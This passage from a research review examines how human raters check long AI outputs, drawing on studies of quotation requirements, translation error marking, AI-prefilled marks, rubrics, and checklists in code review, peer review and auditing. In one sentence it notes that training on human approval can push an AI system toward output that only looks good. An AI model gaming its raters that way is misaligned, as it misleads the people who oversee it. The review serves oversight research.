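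Requiring a quotation should help most with careless raters, such as the crowd workers in Schmidtová and colleagues' study of hotel summaries, most of whom failed easy attention checks. A mathematician who spends a day on a proof probably doesn't need to supply a quotation to show effort. It could help such a rater only by turning a vague impression into something specific enough to test, and the experiments can't separate that benefit from the effect on careless workers.

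A quotation also can't prove every verdict. One passage about adopting dogs shows that a page is relevant, but a passage about something else doesn't show that the whole page is irrelevant. Several workers noticed this and entered "N/A" as their reason for rejecting a page.

Raters of AI outputs can quote a false sentence to show that a report contains an error, but no quotation can show that it contains none. If a form asks for evidence only when the rater finds an error, reporting no errors is the easiest answer. Kutlu and colleagues required a quotation for both verdicts in their study because they feared that workers would otherwise choose whichever answer took less effort. A form for long outputs could ask a rater who accepts a claim to quote the evidence for it from the source, so that accepting takes work as well.

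### Letting a second rater review the reason

In the third version of the task, a first worker gave a verdict and a quotation. Later workers saw both along with the page, decided whether they agreed, and explained why in their own words.

In one case, the first worker called a page "definitely not relevant" to dog adoption but quoted a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer saw the contradiction and corrected the rating. In another, the first worker quoted a page's offer of rescue dogs, and the reviewer lowered the rating slightly because the organisation was in Australia and the searcher seemed to be American. Without the quotation, it would have been hard to tell whether the two workers disagreed about the page or about what the searcher wanted.

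The first workers judged 78% of the pages correctly. According to Kutlu and colleagues, reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong verdicts and made none of the right ones wrong. Together, these results give a final accuracy of 96%, which the researchers report for one judge plus four reviewers. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%, so a project with only one reviewer should expect a smaller gain.

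Even so, 85% is better than the roughly 80% that two workers achieved when each gave a verdict and a quotation independently. Reviewing took the second worker 26 seconds, about as long as judging a page from scratch, so it gave better results but saved no time.

The study can't show how much the quotation contributed, because reviewers also had to explain their decision in writing and no group reviewed a verdict alone. Reviewers could see the first worker's verdict before forming their own. That did little harm here, where a web page takes half a minute to check, but a second rater who faces a 60-page report would be much more tempted to accept the first rater's conclusion.

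Kutlu and colleagues also used the quotations to discard unreliable judgments automatically. If most workers quoted similar passages from a page, the software dropped the judgments of those who quoted something else. This raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the method lowered accuracy. It would be especially risky when people are searching for errors, because the only person to quote a passage may be the only one who found the mistake.

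### Marking errors in translations

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have used span annotation for years. In the most detailed common method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks the exact words that are wrong, chooses the type of error, such as a mistranslation or a grammatical mistake, from a list, and says how serious it is.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) calculated a score from these marks, so the rater never had to decide how good a passage was overall. A minor error usually took 1 point off the score and a major one took off 5, so a passage with one major and two minor errors lost 7 points.

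Crowd workers who gave each translation an overall score ranked some AI systems level with or above human translators. Professional translators using MQM clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems in a different order. The professionals also had more expertise than the crowd workers, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the marks.

MQM is slow and requires trained specialists. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Raters still mark the words that are wrong and label each error minor or major, but they don't classify errors by type. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The marks serve partly as notes, because raters can see all the errors they marked when they choose the score.

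The researchers tested ESA on English-to-German translations from 12 AI systems and one human source. It was faster and cheaper than MQM, and they judged the results equally good. WMT, the main annual competition for translation systems, adopted it the same year. Sorting errors into types helps developers know what to fix, but it seems to add little for finding out which translation is better.

"Quality" in such comparisons mostly refers to how consistent the results of raters and methods are, so it reveals little about sensitivity.

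### Marks prefilled by an AI

Raters using ESA spend much of their time searching for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2025) had an AI mark likely errors in advance. They set it to mark too many rather than too few, reasoning that a rater can delete a false alarm more easily than find an unmarked error. Raters could remove or change the marks and add their own before giving the score.

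The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and the researchers found that the results were as good as before. They also estimated that skipping passages where the AI flagged no problem could reduce costs by almost a quarter. But raters would then never see the errors the AI missed in those passages.

Time per marked error can overstate how much time AI marks save. Suppose a rater spends two minutes on a passage and marks two errors, or 60 seconds per error. If the AI has already marked some errors, the same rater might spend two minutes and end up with four marked errors, or 30 seconds per error, although the passage took just as long. If the extra marks are correct, the rater has still achieved more in the same time, but time per passage is more useful for planning a project.

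Agreement between raters also needs careful interpretation, because two raters who start from the same AI marks will tend to finish with similar ones, even when the AI was wrong. Zouhar and colleagues found little sign that their raters accepted the AI's marks uncritically, but over-reliance may be worse with material that is harder to check than a translated paragraph.

Marks from another person can serve the same purpose. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues asked raters to review and edit existing MQM marks, which came from another rater, an AI or the same rater's earlier attempt. The revised marks were better, mainly because raters found errors that the first pass had missed. Reviewing recorded reasons also improved results in the experiments with web pages.

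Span annotation works unusually well for translation because the source text is next to the translation, each passage is short, and most errors are in particular words. Missing content has no words to mark, so ESA gives raters a "missing" label for it. A contradiction between two chapters of a report has at least two locations, and a useful tool would let the rater link them. A rater who only looks for sentences to mark could overlook errors that affect the whole output, such as a flawed research design.

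### Notes and claim marks in OpenAI's early projects

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early OpenAI paper on training language models with human preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare short AI summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing each post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary. They then read the post and said, on a nine-point scale, which summary was better.

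The order matters because a reader who already knows the post fills in whatever the summary leaves unclear. The note records a first impression that the rater could not recover later. If the rater has written "the author's sister is moving out" and the post is about the author moving out, the note shows that the summary is misleading.

Raters in this project agreed with the researchers' preferences 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. But OpenAI had also selected its raters carefully, trained them and given them regular feedback. The researchers reported no comparison with raters who skipped the written interpretations, so it is unclear how much writing them contributed to the agreement.

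Longer answers with sources needed a different approach. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that searched the web and cited what it found. A rater comparing two of its answers first assessed how trustworthy the sources were, then marked how well the evidence supported the claims in each answer and whether those claims were relevant to the question. After comparing the answers on several separate points, the rater gave an overall preference.

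The raters had to judge whether the sources supported a claim, not independently check whether it was true. That made the job manageable, but an answer could do well by accurately citing an unreliable page. The developers trained the model on the overall preferences, so the claim marks mattered mainly by influencing the rater's final choice. Here too, no control group gave an overall preference without marking claims.

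Both models are long outdated, but later studies have used similar rating procedures. In Hwang and colleagues' study of AI research reports, experts checked claims against their sources much as the WebGPT raters did, but they checked only a few claims per report.

That study also comes closest to providing the missing control, because some of its experts only read and ranked the reports, which took about half as long. There was no correct ranking to compare theirs with, so it is unknown whether the longer procedure made the rankings more accurate. Researchers could test this by planting unsupported claims in the reports and giving both groups the same amount of time. If the experts who marked claims did not catch more of the planted ones, the time spent marking would be better spent reading.

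## Do checklists help reviewers of code and scientific papers find more errors?

A checklist can point a reader to problems they would not have thought of, unlike notes and marks, which record only what the reader has already noticed.

Checklists differ in how much they require of the reviewer. A reminder list names things to look for, but the reviewer can ignore it. A compulsory checklist makes the reviewer record an answer to every item, such as "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A guided checklist also controls where and when the reviewer looks.

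For an AI research report, a reminder might be "check the citations". A compulsory checklist could be a form that reviewers can't submit until they have recorded whether the cited source supports each main claim. A guided checklist could show the claims one at a time, each next to its source, with the same question to answer. The guided version should require the least memory, but it also takes the most time and leaves the reviewer little freedom to follow up a suspicion.

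### Plain and guided checklists in code review

An experiment published in 2022 compared ad hoc code review with review using a plain checklist or a guided one. The researchers hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and randomly assigned each to one of the three methods. Every developer reviewed one small code change with three errors and two large ones with nine and ten errors. The code came from Baum and colleagues' experiment on working memory.

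The researchers took the plain checklist's 18 items from checklists published by Microsoft. Some items covered the whole change, and others applied to each class or method (the building blocks of a Java program). At least one item was relevant to each error, but none gave its location. Developers could leave items blank, though the tool warned them if they tried to finish without marking them all.

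The guided checklist had the same items, but the tool went through the classes and methods one by one. For each, it highlighted the code, showed only the items that applied, and made the developer mark them as checked before continuing. Any difference between the two checklist groups should therefore come from the guidance and not the items.

| Code change | Average share of errors found (all groups) | Possible effects of the checklists |
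|---|---|---|
| Small change | 12.5% | More errors found with the guided checklist |
| Large change A | 7.5% | Fewer errors found with the guided checklist |
| Large change B | 2.4% | More errors found, and faster, with the plain checklist |

None of these effects is reliable. The benefit of the guided checklist in the small change disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the developers' stress, review time and hours already worked. The disadvantage in large change A appeared only after this adjustment.

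The researchers also counted some results as significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. With two checklists, three code changes and two measures of performance, they had at least 12 opportunities to find an effect. Chance alone would produce about one significant result at the 10% level.

The low detection rates are a bigger problem. In large change B, the average developer found about a quarter of an error, so a group of 20 would find around five. One unusually good reviewer could account for much of the difference between two groups. A useful checklist can also appear to have no effect if the task is so hard that most people find nothing with or without it.

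Participants in Baum and colleagues' experiment found a much larger share of the errors in the same code than the developers in the checklist experiment did. Those developers were mostly new to code review, and 39 had already worked at least eight hours that day. On average, they answered fewer than half of the questions about what the large changes did. A checklist item about whether a method handles errors properly is little use to someone who can't tell what the method is for. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about experienced reviewers, who might benefit from a checklist or might already check everything on it.

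The guided checklist had a clearer effect on time. Developers who used it took about half an hour longer on average to complete the experiment than those in the other two groups. The researchers suspect that its strict order became a burden in the large changes, where reviewers need to move around the code in their own way.

A guided checklist could take a long time to complete for a long AI output, because it repeats its questions for every part. Answering five questions about each of 100 claims would take almost an hour and a half, even at 10 seconds per answer.

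The developers also filled in a questionnaire on cognitive load after each review. Those with the plain checklist reported a lower load when reviewing large change B. But for the small change, developers who reported a higher load found more errors, perhaps because finding errors took effort. Asking raters whether a checklist made their work easier is therefore a poor way to find out whether it made them more accurate.

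### Telling reviewers what kind of error to look for

A checklist can influence reviewers by showing them which kinds of error matter, even if they never fill it in. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated this effect from the effect of using the list.

Of the developers recruited online, 150 completed a valid review of 160 lines of code that registered new users for a website. The code contained two security flaws. It copied sensitive user data into a log file if the database reported an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Two security engineers had found both flaws when they tested the task.

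The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also had a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to the code, as would be normal in practice. The shorter one had seven items, all relevant. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

| Group | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
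|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security flaws (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Same instruction and 22-item checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Same instruction and 7-item checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

The instruction had a very large effect, and neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement. Comparing only the first and last groups might have made the checklist look effective, when almost all of the improvement came from one sentence of instructions.

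Counting both flaws together, reviewers without the instruction found 12% and those with it found 54%, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of flaws found divided by the number missed.

The participants' explanations suggest why the checklists added so little. Many who missed the weak password protection lacked the knowledge to recognise it. One person with a checklist considered the method and decided it was a good choice. Others did not pay attention to the checklist, or read it only after the review. It did help some people. One participant, for example, overlooked what the program wrote to the log until a checklist item prompted a second look.

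With only about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points. The code was also short, and the instruction was simple enough to remember throughout the review. A written list might be more useful to someone who has to look for fifteen kinds of error in thousands of lines.

Focusing on one kind of error could also make reviewers miss others. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers had tried to remove all other problems from the code. A rater told to concentrate on the citations in an AI report might pay less attention to whether its conclusions follow from them.

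Still, telling raters which errors matter takes almost no effort and is worth doing before building a more elaborate tool. An experiment on checklists for raters should give the control group the same information, to isolate the effect of the checklist itself.

Braz and colleagues review earlier experiments on checklists, which had mixed results. In one, students with a checklist found more problems in code and raised half as many false alarms as those without. Another experiment with students found no significant difference in efficiency. Two studies in which people reviewed software requirements (descriptions of what a program should do) found no significant difference in the number of errors detected.

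### Reminding peer reviewers what to check

Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which list the information an article must include. For a clinical trial, this includes how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and which result they had planned to use as the main one. Authors often leave some of it out, and editors hope peer reviewers will notice.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a low-effort way to encourage this. They ran one experiment with articles reporting the results of randomised trials, at seven journals, and another with articles describing plans for such trials, at one journal. For a random half of the manuscripts, the journal sent reviewers an extra email that listed ten important items authors often report badly and asked reviewers to check each one and request any missing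 information. Reviewers of the other manuscripts received only the usual instructions.

The researchers then examined the 421 articles that the journals eventually published, without knowing which reviewers had received the email.

| Type of article | Items adequately reported, with reminder | Items adequately reported, without reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results (243 articles) | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
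| Trial plans (178 articles) | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The confidence intervals allow for a small improvement but make a large one unlikely. The trial plans had plenty of room for improvement, since authors adequately reported fewer than half of the items.

What the reviewers did with the reminder is less clear. Some may not have noticed a separate email, or may not have wanted to do extra unpaid work. Reviewers also come from the same fields as the authors and don't necessarily know the guidelines any better. Or they may have asked for the missing information as instructed, and the authors ignored them. We can't tell from the published articles which explanation is correct.

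*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found only two randomised experiments on checklists for peer reviewers, covering 152 manuscripts at a single Spanish medical journal. The average effect on the quality of the final article was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61. That range includes both slight harm and considerable benefit, so the experiments don't establish whether checklists work.

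Adding a reviewer with expertise in statistics had a larger effect (0.58 standard deviations), though this estimate also came from two small experiments at the same journal. The effect is consistent with the results on missing expertise, since a statistician can recognise problems that another reviewer would not understand even if a checklist mentioned them.

Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire experts to check articles against the guidelines, and cite two experiments in which this greatly improved reporting. One of these also appears in the 2016 meta-analysis as a checklist experiment, because a senior statistician used a reporting checklist to review the manuscripts. The effect of a checklist is therefore hard to separate from that of the person using it. A specialist whose job is to complete the checklist may use it very differently from a busy reviewer who receives it by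 email.

### Making novices answer every item

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested a much more demanding checklist in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed online training and then assessed one manuscript with the COBPeer tool.

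The tool covered eight important topics from the reporting guideline. For each topic, it listed every piece of information the paper should have included, and the novice said whether each was there. If any was missing, the topic counted as inadequately reported. The novice also compared the trial's main outcome, such as survival after a year, with the one registered in advance, to see whether the researchers had switched it. The tool then wrote a review that listed the missing information.

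For comparison, the researchers recorded which of these problems the original peer reviewers of the same manuscripts had mentioned. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, provided the reference verdicts. In the table, every inadequately reported item counts as an error.

| Item | Sensitivity, COBPeer | Sensitivity, usual review | Specificity, COBPeer | Specificity, usual review |
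|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reporting topics | 86% | 20% | 61% | 77% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 95% | 88% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 11% | 77% | 98% |

The novices found far more of the problems but also raised more false alarms. Overall, they judged an average of 6.4 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.0 for the usual reviewers.

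The novices' accuracy depended heavily on the question. They did very well at checking whether a manuscript gave a registration number, which is easy to check. On the question about harms to patients, they flagged nearly every manuscript, whether or not there was a problem, so their sensitivity of 97% means little.

Some of these false alarms arose because the tool's standard was stricter than the experts'. Under the tool's rules, a topic counted as inadequate if a single detail was missing, while the experts judged it inadequate only if the gap would cause real difficulty for a systematic review. Many of the novices' complaints may therefore have been accurate but unimportant. A checklist for AI outputs could reduce this problem by including a question about how much an omission matters, though novices may not know the answer.

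The novices' flags were more trustworthy than the usual reviewers', despite the novices' lower specificity. Of the 593 items the novices flagged, 352 (59%) were inadequate, compared with 80 of the 211 (38%) that the usual reviewers flagged. The usual reviewers flagged 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their comments on missing information gave almost no indication of where the experts would find a problem. Whether more detections justify more false alarms depends on how long the false alarms take to clear up.

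The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist. The novices had special training, only one task and a tool that prompted them at every step, and they knew they were taking part in research. The usual reviewers had to judge the whole manuscript, and the researchers counted a problem as missed if nobody mentioned it. Some reviewers may have noticed missing information but not mentioned it because they considered other flaws more urgent. The usual process did have the advantage of more reviewers, with an average of 2.5 per manuscript compared with one novice.

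To isolate the effect of the tool, researchers would have to train two groups of novices the same way, ask both to look only for missing information, and give only one group the tool. The security experiment suggests that the group without the tool might also do much better than the usual reviewers.

The two peer-review studies measured different outcomes, so they don't establish that optional reminders fail and compulsory answers work. Chauvin and colleagues measured what reviewers detected in a manuscript, while Speich and colleagues measured what appeared in the published article. Reviewers who received the email may also have detected more problems, and nobody checked whether the novices' reviews would have led authors to improve their articles.

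For most ratings of AI outputs, error detection is the more relevant outcome, because developers use the rater's verdict directly. If the rater's comments go back to an AI for revision, whether the AI acts on them also matters.

Both studies also concerned missing information, which checklists are unusually well suited to catching. A reviewer can confirm that an article states how many patients dropped out without knowing whether the number is right. But a complete AI report can still be wrong, and a rater given an item such as "Is the reasoning sound?" still has to do the difficult part, which is judging the reasoning.

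Chauvin and colleagues suggest that novices check the reporting first and senior reviewers concentrate on questions that require expertise. A similar arrangement could work for research reports written by AI. A less specialised rater would check that every cited source exists and contains the quoted figures, and an expert would then judge the argument.

### Scoring rubrics for AI outputs

People who rate AI outputs often use a rubric, a checklist with a score for each item. A rubric for a legal memo might award a point for naming the relevant statute and subtract one for citing an invented case.

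Applying a checklist carefully takes a lot of work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups of annotators separately judged whether AI outputs, including research reports, met individual rubric items. They could mark an item as satisfied only if they found positive evidence for it in the output and the output met all of the item's mandatory conditions. The researchers then rechecked the evidence for every disagreement. The annotation took about 500 hours.

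Such rules should make it harder to give an output the benefit of the doubt, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by having people rate AI outputs on the same task with and without a rubric. The closest is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers judged AI work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments or reviewing a contract. For some tasks, a lawyer scored three outputs one at a time with a rubric written by legal experts. For others, the lawyer saw the outputs in pairs and chose the better one without a rubric.

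The researchers created the differences in quality themselves so that they would know which output was better. They instructed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version, which differed in qualities such as depth, precision and completeness.

| Measure | Scoring with a rubric | Comparing pairs without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
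| Correlation with the intended ranking, after combining the lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Guessing would rank the intended better version higher 50% of the time, so the rubric scores were only slightly better than chance. The correlation would be 1 if the lawyers' combined ranking always matched the intended one, and around 0 if the two were unrelated. The correlation for the comparisons is much higher than their 66.9% success rate might suggest, because combining many lawyers' verdicts cancels out much of the error in individual verdicts.

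This test does not isolate the effect of rubrics, because the format changed too. People may find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one alone, whatever criteria they use. A fairer experiment would have lawyers compare pairs of outputs with and without a rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform such comparisons, but they did not test this.

Length explains part of the result, because the better versions were usually longer and people often prefer longer answers. The researchers had some lawyers judge new pairs in which the weaker version was longer, and estimated from these that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have chosen the better version about 56% of the time, which is close to the result for rubrics. But a longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more exceptions,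 so this adjustment could also remove some of the lawyers' skill.

The rubrics also may not have measured the qualities that the researchers varied. When they compared two versions on a single rubric item, the scores were the same about three quarters of the time. Two memos can both earn a point for mentioning the right statute, even if one explains its consequences much better. A rubric that ranks memos poorly might still help a lawyer notice a missing crucial deadline, but this experiment did not test that.

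Rubric quality can matter a great deal. In a small experiment for *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better of two AI responses for 100 examples. They were 92% accurate with rubrics written by people and 61% accurate with rubrics written by an AI model, Google's Gemini. *RubricBench* did not test them without a rubric, so it is unclear whether the AI-written rubrics helped slightly or misled them. Newer models may write better rubrics, but a project that generates rubrics automatically should still have experts check a sample before raters rely on them.

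Rubrics can also make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubric wording made AI judges agree more with each other but not with humans. This might also happen with human raters if they all follow the same bad rule.

Some disagreement comes from unclear requests, and extra criteria can help with this. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gave evaluators follow-up questions and answers that specified what the user wanted. This sometimes increased agreement among human evaluators, and did so more consistently among AI judges. People agreed much more often when one response met more of the specified requirements than the other. The AI responses in that study are now dated, but raters still need to know what the user wanted.

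### Errors and qualities outside the list

Even a good checklist covers only what its designers thought of. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, compared human experts' summaries of legal cases with a 26-item checklist that other experts had designed for such summaries. 78% of the summaries contained facts that the checklist did not cover, with an average of 6.8 such facts. These made up about a tenth of the text. A rater who used only the checklist would give an AI summary no credit for including such facts and would not notice if they were wrong.

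A longer checklist would cover more of these facts, but it would also take longer to use and might encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. In the security experiment, the researchers cut an official checklist from 78 items to 22 because earlier work suggested that people are less likely to read a long one.

Another option is to use a checklist only for difficult cases. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tried this with AI judges. They had each judge evaluate the same responses ten times and added a checklist only when its verdicts varied. This produced a statistically significant improvement in comparisons between two responses for 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but no significant improvement in scores on a scale for any combination. Projects with human raters could similarly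 use a detailed checklist only for outputs on which two people disagree, but it would then not help catch errors that both had missed.

A form can also leave space for problems outside the list, as in the experiment with 70 developers, who were asked to report any error they noticed. A list can narrow what people look for, and some auditors have judged the risk of fraud less accurately with a checklist than without one. Raters might therefore use that space more if they read the output and wrote down their concerns before seeing the checklist.

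## Why have some auditors done worse with checklists?

An external auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly represent its finances. This is much like rating a long AI output. The auditor has far more evidence than anyone can keep in working memory, most of it shows no problems, and the managers who prepared the accounts want them to look good. Training on human approval can similarly push an AI system toward output that looks good.

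The comparison between auditors and people who review AI outputs has limits. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers who know auditors concentrate on the riskiest accounts can put a false figure in one that seems safe. Most errors in AI outputs, by contrast, are probably ordinary mistakes. Auditors may also hesitate to pursue a problem they have noticed. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Blum and Hatfield, who suggest that people alert to risks in the accounts are also alert to risks to themselves, such as a supervisor's disapproval. Someone who flags an error in an AI report, however, rarely has to confront its author.

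In most of the audit experiments, participants read a short description of a company and rated the risk of fraud. They did not have to find specific errors, so the results are more relevant to a rater's overall verdict on an output than to the number of errors the rater would find in it.

### Two experiments on fraud checklists

Auditing standards describe warning signs of fraud, which auditors call red flags. Examples include a board of directors that one family dominates and bonuses that depend on very ambitious sales targets. Accounting firms often put these signs into a questionnaire, and the auditor marks whether each one is present.

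In 1989, the accounting researcher Pincus compared auditors who used such a questionnaire with auditors who did not. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* reports that the questionnaire made no significant difference to their ratings of fraud risk at a company that had not committed fraud. But when the company had committed fraud, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it. This roughly means that the questionnaire made auditors worse at detecting fraud without making them better at recognizing when there was none.

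Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, had 69 auditors assess a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Those with a standard risk checklist again gave lower ratings. However, every participant assessed a fraudulent company, so the checklist may have made auditors less suspicious of all companies without making them worse at telling fraudulent ones from honest ones. Pincus's experiment is better evidence on this point because it included both honest and fraudulent companies.

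Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard audit programme, which is a general list of tests to carry out. These auditors planned less effective fraud tests than auditors without a programme, judged against a benchmark validated by experts. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests, but they were more inclined to consult a fraud specialist. A checklist that leads auditors to rate the risk lower could therefore also make them less likely to seek a useful second opinion.

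Other aids have helped auditors. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) reviews several examples. In one experiment, auditors found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls when they used a questionnaire. In another, an aid made auditors think about the harm that could follow if they approved the accounts. They became more willing to insist that the client reduce the stated value of its obsolete stock, even though the client objected.

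The results may be mixed because the tasks were different. A checklist can divide up a search for separate weaknesses, much like the search for missing information in medical papers, where novices with a compulsory checklist did well. An auditor who rates the risk of fraud has to judge strong, weak and irrelevant signs together, and an ordinary checklist doesn't help with that.

### Ignoring what is not on the list

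Pincus suspected that auditors with the questionnaire considered fewer of the relevant facts. She also suggested that unaided auditors concentrated on bad signs, while the questionnaire drew attention to a more even mixture of good, neutral and bad ones. Considering an even mixture may not be the best way to find a fraud that someone has tried to hide. Her results could not confirm either explanation.

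Van Rinsum and colleagues point to a similar effect with computer aids, whose users sometimes fail to act on a problem because the computer did not alert them to it. A paper checklist could have the same effect if the user assumes that it covers everything important. This is plausible, but the fraud experiments provide little direct evidence for it because they did not record which facts the auditors overlooked.

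### Dilution by irrelevant facts

Dilution occurs when irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information on someone's judgment. A company's decision to cancel one of its 11 annual holidays, for example, has no bearing on whether its managers have committed fraud. Yet auditors in earlier experiments rated the risk of fraud lower when they read facts like this alongside the real warning signs.

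Wood tested whether a checklist reduces or worsens dilution. The participants were 140 senior auditors with an average of just over three years' experience. They read about a fictional textbook publisher and rated its risk of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher than normal).

Wood varied whether the company had strong or weak warning signs, whether the description included six irrelevant facts, and whether participants completed a red-flag checklist. Partners and managers from accounting firms had rated the six facts to confirm that they were irrelevant.

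| Warning signs | Checklist | Rating with relevant facts only | Rating with irrelevant facts added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 | −0.50 |
| Strong | No | 6.07 | 6.60 | +0.53 |
| Weak | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 | −0.76 |
| Weak | No | 5.61 | 5.37 | −0.24 |

On average, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings by 0.63 points among auditors with the checklist and raised them by 0.15 points among those without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.04), but it would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

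Wood attributes the result to auditors comparing the client with the typical fraudulent company that a list of red flags describes. They then treat any detail that doesn't match as a sign of honesty, even if the detail is irrelevant.

But the table doesn't show that the checklist made judgments worse overall. Although auditors with the checklist were more prone to dilution, they distinguished the two companies more clearly in both conditions. With irrelevant facts included, they rated the company with strong warning signs 1.68 points above the one with weak signs, compared with 1.23 points for auditors without the checklist. With relevant facts only, the gaps were 1.42 and 0.46 points. Each group had only 15 to 20 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

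The checklist also took time. Participants who used it needed an average of 26 minutes, compared with 23 for the others.

Long AI reports contain many irrelevant facts that could dilute a rater's judgment. Tidy formatting, a long bibliography and correct historical background may make a rater more confident in a conclusion that depends on none of them. A checklist with a separate item for each could make this worse.

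Expressing the risk as a frequency instead of a probability may reduce dilution. For instance, an auditor might estimate how many of 100 similar companies would have committed fraud. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) found less dilution when auditors used frequencies. Experience may also help, since an earlier study that Wood cites found dilution among senior auditors but not among partners and experienced managers, who rank above them.

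### False reassurance

A checklist can also reassure people about questions it doesn't cover. Van Rinsum and colleagues showed this with 55 auditors in the Netherlands, who had an average of five years' experience. All of them worked for one of the Big Four, the largest international accounting firms.

Each auditor judged two accounting decisions by a fictional company. In one, the company chose a low value for a patent, which reduced its profit. In the other, it recorded profit from an unfinished construction project whose final cost was uncertain. Both decisions were aggressive, meaning they stretched the accounting rules without clearly breaking them.

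About half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist for each case, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the construction project. The items, taken from a checklist that auditors use in practice, covered only whether the accounts disclosed certain information, such as how the company had calculated its revenue. The accounts disclosed everything relevant, but this had no bearing on whether the company's decisions were reasonable.

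The researchers also told some auditors that the company's management had hired them, and others that an independent audit committee had. The auditors then rated each decision from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable).

| Who hired the auditor | Case | Rating without checklist | Rating with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Patent | 3.77 | 6.93 |
| Management | Construction project | 3.69 | 6.57 |
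| Audit committee | Patent | 4.67 | 5.46 |
| Audit committee | Construction project | 4.67 | 4.92 |

The checklist raised the ratings by about three points among auditors who worked for management and by less than one point among those who worked for the audit committee. The cases had no single correct answer, so auditors who accepted the accounting were not necessarily wrong. But the checklist contained no evidence about whether the accounting was acceptable, so completing it should not have changed the ratings.

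The number of ticks does not seem to explain the effect. On average, auditors marked two to three items per list as missing, and those who marked more did not rate the accounting as less acceptable. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that going through the list put auditors in a less critical frame of mind. If so, the auditors did not seem to notice, because all four groups tended to agree that they had looked at the accounts very critically.

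The journal version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), focuses more narrowly on whether a checklist makes auditors appointed by management more likely to favour their client. The interpretation is that a satisfactory checklist gives people an excuse to reach the conclusion they already have a reason to prefer.

A rater can have such a reason too. A programmer who needs an AI's code change before a deadline may be glad to see that it has tests, documentation and a clear description, and then look less critically at whether it works. This is another reason to have one person check completeness and another judge substance.

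### Stopping too early

People who review a lot of material have to decide when they have seen enough. Completing a checklist makes it easy to stop, even if important documents remain unread.

In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding studied this decision by having 20 experienced auditors think aloud. The task was unusually similar to rating a long output. Each auditor received a folder about a wine producer, containing 89 documents and 124 pages, and had to identify the most important risks for an audit. They could read as much as they liked. On average, they looked at 45 documents and found 3.1 of the seven major risks.

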